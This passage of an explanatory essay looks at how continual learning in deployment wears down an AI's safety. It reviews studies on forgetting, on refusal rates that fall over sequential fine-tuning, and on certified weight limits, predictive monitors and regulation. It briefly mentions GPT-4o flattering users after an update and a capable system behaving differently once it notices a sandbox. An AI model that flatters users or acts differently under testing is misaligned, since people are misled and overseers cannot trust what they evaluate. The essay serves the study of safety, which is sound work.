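| Model | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After supervised training on B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

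Both trained models are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the right ones more likely, so the model mostly keeps its original preference for A. Supervised training shifts the model towards whichever answer the dataset contains.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language model. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58% in the image network. Models trained only on their own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as models trained with full reinforcement learning. When the researchers chose supervised labels that kept the KL divergence as low as possible, the image network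 forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model therefore protects old skills, and on-policy data encourages this.

Work in 2026 supports the ranking of the two methods but weakens the rest of the argument. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks, one after another. With supervised training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.8% when tested on each task just after learning it, but 40.3% on the same tasks at the end. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the average fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. Reinforcement learning lost about half as much, but 11 points over five tasks is still a large loss for a system meant to keep learning.

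Luo and colleagues also argue that the KL divergence on the new task is the wrong thing to watch. They proved that the fall in the average score on an old task is at most

B·√(H·K/2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a K of 0.0001 limits the fall to 7 points. A K of 0.01 allows a fall of 71 points, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes. Divergence on the new task can stand in for K only if the old and new tasks are alike. Corrections to database queries are not much like requests for malware, so a low divergence on tonight's corrections would say little about CodeBot's refusals. Fortunately, its developer could keep a set of harmful requests and measure K on those directly.

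Shenfeld and colleagues trained without the KL penalty that many reinforcement-learning methods add, although Luo and colleagues describe their paper, *RL's Razor*, as partly crediting that penalty. When Luo and colleagues added the penalty to GRPO, models of all three sizes learned more slowly, and their final accuracy didn't consistently improve.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction that more divergence goes with more forgetting. This held on one dataset, but on the other, more divergence often went with less forgetting, and each comparison covered only six training methods. The theoretical evidence is also limited. In the analysis in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training without replay eventually removes the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning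 does not. But the target for reinforcement learning in that analysis includes the old behaviour by design. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives this as a reason to compare the targets as well as the methods.

These experiments measured abilities but did not measure refusals. A model can also stay close to the original and still learn the wrong thing, as GPT-4o did when an OpenAI update that used reinforcement learning made it flatter users.

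### A test before each release

Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before release, but a five-hour update cycle limits the kinds of tests it can run. Automated suites can catch a fall in coding skill in that time, while human red-teamers can't start again every five hours. If a thorough safety evaluation took a week, Cursor could release 33 more checkpoints before the results for the first one came back.

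Other designs have no place for a release test. In OpenClaw-RL, separate parts of the system serve the model, collect conversations, judge them and train, all at the same time and without waiting for each other. A release test would make the other parts wait, which the design is meant to avoid. CLaaS, the open-source tool for personal assistants, updates the weights before the next reply.

People who think learning in deployment is only more fine-tuning can fairly respond that testing doesn't guarantee much in ordinary releases either. OpenAI tested the update that made GPT-4o flatter users and released it anyway. But OpenAI at least had a fixed version to examine afterwards and an earlier one to restore.

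### What happens over many rounds

Most research on how fine-tuning affects safety covers one round. If each round did a little more damage, a long series would be much worse than the single-round results suggest. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this with three harmless tasks, which were completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained an adapter on 5,000 examples of each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next, in all six possible orders. After every round, they sent the model 240 harmful requests and counted how many it carried out. For Llama-3-8B, the share was 5.8% before any training:

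| Order of tasks | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Average | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

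On average, the harm grew by 17 percentage points in the first round, 7 in the second and 4 in the third. Mistral-7B carried out 52.1% of the requests before the first round, and 64.3%, 70.8% and 68.7% after the three rounds in turn. Some rounds undid part of the damage (for example, training on code brought Llama down from 38.8% to 24.6%), but no sequence brought either model back to its starting point.

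The order mattered a great deal. Science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when they came first, and by 13 and 22 points when they came last. With 240 requests, differences of a few points may be chance, but the differences between first and last are much larger. A developer who tested a batch of data on the release model could therefore badly underestimate its effect on a model that had already been through other updates.

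Harm can occur without a change of task. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models only on code, in three batches totaling 5,000 examples, Llama's rate rose by 22.9 points and Mistral's by 17.5. This setup is closer to CodeBot's situation. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, was less affected in the original three-task experiment, where its rate rose from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%, depending on the order of the tasks.

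Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tested a longer sequence by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The model's safety score started at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 after successive rounds. The losses grew over the first three rounds and then shrank. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a floor of about 20 on the refusal rate. That floor can't fully explain it, because refusals make up only a third of the score, which also covers truthfulness and bias.

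They also found that order hardly mattered, with scores between 40.5 and 44.9 after three rounds. The composite score, which averages refusals with truthfulness and bias, may explain part of the disagreement. If truthfulness and bias had stayed the same across orders, a spread of 4.4 points in the average would mean a spread of about 13 in refusals, compared with 32 for Llama-3. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also used more varied tasks, including one in another language.

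Both papers therefore show that harm builds up over several rounds and eventually slows, but only after results have become far worse than at the start. Neither gives much evidence about hundreds of rounds. Guo and colleagues used 25,000 examples in total, which a CodeBot learning from 2,500 corrections a night would reach in ten days. One big round may also have different effects from many small ones. Many updates could also cause loss of plasticity, though the experiments on that used far more data.

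### Safety training that comes last

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and its weights stay fixed once it is released. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety measures and argues that learning in deployment removes it.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that refusals, for example, could fail even if the trained rule survived. If a model's idea of what counts as harm or deception shifts, the same rule will cover different requests. Another example is data filtering, in which some developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. A frozen model can look up a limited amount of such material during a conversation, but an agent that learns from its work could acquire it permanently.

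Developers could respond by adding safety training to every update. The essay describes a hypothetical model that gets a little character training, which teaches it stable values, each day before it goes back to users. Daily updates might also have a benefit, according to the essay, because a developer who noticed a failure in use could correct it within a day or so instead of waiting for the next major version.

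The best evidence that this could work comes from the same study of Llama and Mistral. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples in each round. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with a refusal, and 150 were harmless but suspicious-sounding requests with a helpful answer. In one version, the model learned to imitate the written responses. In another, it learned to match the original model's probabilities on the same examples. These are averages over three orders:

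| Training | Llama: harmful requests carried out | Llama: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests carried out | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and written responses | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and original probabilities | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
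| Tasks and both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The harmless requests come from a test whose prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. The models learned the three tasks about equally well in every version. Matching the original model preserved its behaviour, including its faults. This is fine for Llama, but Mistral still carried out nearly half the harmful requests. Imitating refusals made both models safer than they were at the start, but made Mistral much less useful. With both signals, the order of tasks no longer mattered much, and Llama's rate stayed between 0.8% and 2.1% across all six task orders.

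Guo and colleagues had less success with a similar method. Although they made safety examples 10% of the data in each round, the score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three rounds and to 50.9 after five. Their examples came from a different source, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had kept only prompts the original model already handled correctly. Mixing in safety data therefore seems to work well only if the developer chooses it carefully.

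Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning erodes refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same erosion after one round of training on mathematics, sentiment labels or code, and treats it as catastrophic forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that ordinary forgetting does not fully explain it, because as few as ten harmful examples quickly damage the internal directions that a model uses to refuse. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns a harmful request into a refusal, which would also explain why refusals are easy to restore.

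The answer matters for monitoring. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in Mistral's activations most closely linked to refusal. In the version that matched the original probabilities, the direction barely moved (a cosine similarity of 0.976), yet the model carried out 46.7% of the harmful requests. In the version that imitated refusals, the direction moved a lot (0.718), and the model carried out 1.0%. Barez proposes checking whether the original refusal mechanism is intact, but a program that did this would have flagged the safer model.

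Safety examples also don't make up for the loss of data filtering. A CodeBot that had learned from users how to write an exploit might refuse to write one, but it would still have the capability.

### Where the view holds

| System | Developer chooses the data | Test before each release | Limited number of updates | Safety training in or after each update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new version | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Usually |
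| Composer | No, but Cursor designs the reward | Yes | No stated limit | Not reported |
| OpenClaw-RL | No | No | No | No |

The view that learning in deployment is only more fine-tuning fits systems like Composer fairly well. Many people share one checkpoint, which the developer tests and keeps fixed long enough for it to have its own test report. Results from fine-tuning experiments should apply to such systems almost directly, so their developers should expect training on harmless data to weaken refusals unless they prevent it. They also need to compare each checkpoint with the original release, because the damage builds up over several rounds of training.

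The view that learning in deployment is only more fine-tuning fails for an assistant that updates its weights between replies, separately for each user. Each gradient step is still ordinary fine-tuning, but nobody chose the data or tested the result, and the version a tester examined may no longer exist an hour later. The view also doesn't cover agents that learn by writing notes, since that involves no gradient steps.

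For every system that learns from its users, the developer in the thought experiment can train the laboratory copy on the same examples only after the deployed model has produced them, because users respond to what the model does. Fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because their datasets exist in advance. A developer cannot reproduce what happened to CodeBot between January and July until July.

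## Limiting and testing a system that keeps changing

A developer can't know in January what CodeBot will learn by July, but can limit how far updates may change it, and can run trial histories in advance to try to predict where real ones will lead. Both approaches are at an early stage. Proofs about an updated model's behaviour so far cover only very small networks or the final layers of a larger model, and the clearest working forecast covers what happens within a single context window.

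### A certified box of weights

Most research on forgetting measures the damage after an update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) limit the damage beforehand by looking for a region around the current weights in which every model meets a chosen standard, such as 90% accuracy on an old task. Developers can then train the model with any method on any data, and if the new weights fall outside the region, the program moves them back to the region's edge. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the training data.

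In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To check a box, the program works through the network one layer at a time to find the range of outputs it could give with any weights in the box. Suppose a model scores refusing a request at 2w₁ and complying at 2w₂, and does whichever scores higher. If the box keeps w₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and w₂ between 0.5 and 0.7, refusing scores at least 1.8 and complying at most 1.4, so every model in the box refuses. If w₂ could reach 0.95, complying could score 1.9, and the guarantee would fail.

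The program searches for the largest box T that satisfies

(1/N)·Σ (worst error on example i for any weights in T) ≤ δ

where N is the number of test examples and δ the highest acceptable error rate. To extend the result from those examples to all similar data with confidence 1 − β, the error has to stay below δ by a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). At 99% confidence, that margin is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.5 with 10,000. "Similar" means drawn from the same source. A certificate for CodeBot's refusals would therefore survive malicious training data, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who searched for unusual requests.

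Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only one network in full, a handwritten-digit recogniser with two convolutional layers of eight channels each, followed by one ordinary layer. For a larger image network, and for text classifiers that use the outputs of commercial language models, they certified only the final layers and froze the rest. The calculated ranges widen as a network gets deeper, so the limits on a large model's early layers would have to be so tight that those layers could hardly change.

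The extra computing time is modest. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training, and 13 of the extra 27 seconds were spent finding the box.

The larger drawback is that the model learns new tasks less well. In one digit experiment, a model whose weights were confined to the box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a sample of that task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%. CodeBot's developer could use last month's requests as the sample, but those requests would be a poor guide to a library that comes out next month. Over several tasks, the weights also have to stay inside every earlier box, and the region where the boxes overlap can shrink but never grow. Developers who keep some old data can avoid this by calculating a new box around the current weights.

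Certifying a whole language model would take much tighter bounds for deep networks. Knowing which weight changes don't affect the model's refusals would also help. The local learning coefficient describes much the same region of weights, since it measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. But researchers estimate it from samples, and the samples could miss a bad model inside the region.

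### Updates that leave the released file intact

*In-Cell Learning* describes a method that sacrifices any guarantee about behaviour to work on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It starts from a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. The file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with one scale for each block of weights. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. An update can move the weight anywhere in that interval, and rounding it again with the same scale gives the original code.

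The limit is part of the formula for each updated weight:

w = ŵ + M·tanh(s·x)

Here ŵ is the value in the released file, M is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval minus a small safety margin, and s is a fixed number. The value x comes from the product of two thin matrices, as in an adapter, and training changes only those matrices. Because tanh is always between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its interval, however long training lasts. In the example M is 0.049, so the weight becomes 0.337 if s·x is 1 and 0.349 if s·x is 10.

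The paper divides its case into eight claims:

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The intervals contain other good models | Measured | Perplexity on unrelated text fell from 28.5 to 26.0 as the weights moved from their rounded values towards the originals |
| The limit holds in practice | Measured | In an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion limited weights kept their codes through six updates |
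| Training can't move a weight out of its interval | Proved | Follows from the formula |
| The intervals can hold new knowledge | Measured | Models learned 83–99% of a set of real facts |
| The model can use that knowledge | Measured | It combined facts from separate sentences |
| Developers can estimate how much will fit | Measured, weakly | Two methods of estimation worked and two failed |
| Rounding again makes new room | Measured | Each renewal cost about 0.8 points of average benchmark score |
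| Renewal can continue without limit | Open | The scales were still growing after nine renewals |

The proof assumes that the computer stores weights precisely enough. In each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion fell outside its interval at the sixth update.

Even a perfect proof would guarantee only that the developer can recover the released file exactly. The paper acknowledges that the updated model is a different model, and that the release's test results don't carry over to it. Staying inside the intervals doesn't ensure that the model works, either. After one training run went badly wrong, the researchers moved the model's weights back into their intervals, but it still had a perplexity of 2.1 million.

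An ordinary adapter also lets a developer restore the original, because it is kept separate from the weights. But forcing an adapter's changes into the intervals reduced forgetting, measured as damage to predictions on unrelated text, in all sixteen runs that allowed a comparison.

The room for new learning also runs out. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each update used up 15–22% of the remaining room. If each of CodeBot's nightly updates used up 20%, only 4% of the original room would remain after two weeks. CodeBot would then learn almost nothing, but the file would still pass every check. Rounding the updated weights again restores the room but creates a new file, which needs its own tests. The paper treats the new file as a major version and the updates in between as minor ones.

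In the fullest test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned six sets of facts in turn, rehearsing earlier ones, with a renewal after every second set. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But its score on each new set, measured just after training, fell from 0.76 to 0.38 in one run and from 0.82 to 0.45 in the other. Every set came from the same generator, so the kind of data never changed. The method is also untested on skills or refusals.

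A developer would also want to predict how much a planned update will change the model's behaviour. The paper's prediction, which used a simplified measure of curvature, underestimated the real change by a factor of 16 to 383. Until a better measure exists, a limit on the weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change.

### Character training before every release

Developers could also let the weights change freely and repair the model's character after each update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests daily character training for this, modeled on Cursor's loop, but Jackson and colleagues mention no such step, and nobody has reported trying it in a product.

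The closest evidence comes from mixing safety examples into ordinary updates. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, after which harmful requests on a jailbreak test succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 safety samples from the models' original post-training kept the rate at about 2% and prevented most of the drop in the models' scores on values.

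This fits the results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who protected refusals through three rounds with a dose of about 9%. A small dose might not work for hundreds of rounds, especially as Guo and colleagues saw safety decline over five rounds despite a 10% dose. Reusing the same examples might also do harm. *In-Cell Learning* found that replaying one fixed set of sentences at every update was worse than replaying nothing, because the model memorised them. Fresh samples from a large pool worked well. A developer would probably need new character examples for each round, and separate tests to check that the training had restored more than the rehearsed answers.

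*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next essay in the same series, suggests limiting how far the updated model can depart from the release model while it writes. The developer keeps the release model running and sums the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the whole reply. If the total passes a threshold, the release model takes over. Ideally, training under this rule would teach the updated model to depart from the release model only where its new knowledge matters. The essay leaves open whether the idea is promising. The limit would also do little about a short harmful reply that stayed under the threshold.

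### Trial histories and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues would test the process of change instead of each new version. Their plan has two parts, a sandbox that generates trial histories and a monitor that learns to forecast from them:

1. The tester starts many copies of the released system and takes each through a long series of sessions. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the replies, or from the system's own choices about what to do next.
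2. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it as it would in deployment, by changing its notes, its weights or both.
3. At regular intervals, the tester pauses learning and measures the copy's capabilities and propensities. The pause also keeps the copy from learning from the test.
4. The tester trains a separate model, the predictive monitor, on the results. Given a copy's current state and its coming sessions, the monitor predicts what a later test will find.
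5. After release, the monitor follows real copies and warns the developer if one seems to be heading somewhere bad or is becoming hard to predict.

For CodeBot, a tester might simulate 500 customers for 180 days and test each copy every 10 days. That gives 9,000 test results and takes 9 million requests if each test uses 1,000. A monitor trained on these results might then estimate a 10% chance that one customer's CodeBot will refuse less than 95% of malware requests by the end of next month. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. A monitor trained this way can't reliably predict changes too small for its tests to detect.

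The histories are useful even without a monitor. They show how often ordinary use leads to a bad profile and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

As a working example of a monitor, Pacchiardi and colleagues point to Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. That study treats a model's persona as a belief that it revises as examples build up in the context window. In a simple version of this idea,

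odds after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how much more likely each example is under the new persona than under the old one. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and r is 2. The new persona then has a probability of 3% after 5 examples, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. Someone who looked only at the first five examples would see almost no change, but the formula predicts the switch. Bigelow and colleagues apply their model to five kinds of persona. It also covers steering vectors, which in their account change the starting odds and so make the switch come earlier or later.

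This is encouraging because it shows that a sudden change can be predictable. But the weights stay fixed in these experiments, and the examples lose their effect when the session ends. The formula also uses only one number, the odds. Nobody knows which few numbers would summarise a model's state well enough to forecast its behaviour over months of weight updates. Probes and curvature are candidates, though probes may need repair after each update.

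### Whether trial histories resemble real ones

A monitor trained on simulated customers may fail on real ones. In many designs the simulated customers are language models, which may be more patient or predictable than programmers with a deadline. A capable system might also notice that it is in a sandbox and behave differently. Even if the simulated histories were realistic, chaos or an undiscovered attractor could make the forecasts wrong.

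Pacchiardi and colleagues accept most of this. They call for simulated users who react realistically and monitors that report their own uncertainty. They also argue that the severity of the problem is an empirical question, which testers can start to answer now with assistants that keep notes. They intend their method to work alongside output filters, readable memory and channels for reporting problems, so that if a forecast misses a problem, another safeguard may still catch it.

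That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't yet answer the objection. A direct test would forecast the behaviour of a few hundred real copies, with their owners' consent, and compare the forecasts with later measurements. Cursor already has suitable records for a shared model. But old records can't fully replace live trials, because the users in them were reacting to an earlier version.

Developers can also build systems that are easier to forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two slightly different copies of a system closer together over time. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for stable retraining guarantees this in simple models, but a version that applies to deep networks is still missing. Another option is to let a system accumulate experience only for as long as forecasts stay reliable. If forecasts for CodeBot were good for 30 days, its developer could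 return it to the release checkpoint every month and carry over only approved notes. A circuit breaker would pause or undo learning when the monitor could no longer predict how the system would change.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators already have a procedure for products that will change. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

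Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret this requirement to mean that makers must show in advance that updates are safe, and they present their certified box as a way to meet it. A plan can instead include tests that each update must pass after training, which is a weaker standard than proof and closer to what Cursor does with Composer.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider planned and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers of these continually learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

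General-purpose models come under separate rules, some of which depend on how much computing was used to train the model. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use. There could eventually be as many different models as users. Monitoring models after release would help, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that the code of practice for the AI Act already calls for it.

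Learning from use also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, another company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't detect it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. One option Wilf-Townsend considers is regulating how developers allow their models to change, which is close to approving a plan for those changes.

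Change plans suit devices with a narrow purpose. If software looks for tumours in scans, the regulator can say what it is for and doctors can eventually check its answers. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls for a new review of a product's intended use when its model is fine-tuned for a different task, but not when the model is retrained for its original one. In both cases the developer should test the whole system against a frozen baseline and keep the old checkpoint. This distinction is hard to apply to CodeBot. Learning a new database library is clearly part of its job, but becoming fluent in exploits while helping security researchers could count as the same task or a new one.

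A plan for Composer could list the tests that each checkpoint must pass. An assistant that changes its weights between replies has no checkpoint to hold back, so a regulator would have to approve the update rule itself. Approval would require evidence of how the rule changes the model over months of use, which neither proofs nor trial histories can yet provide for a large language model.
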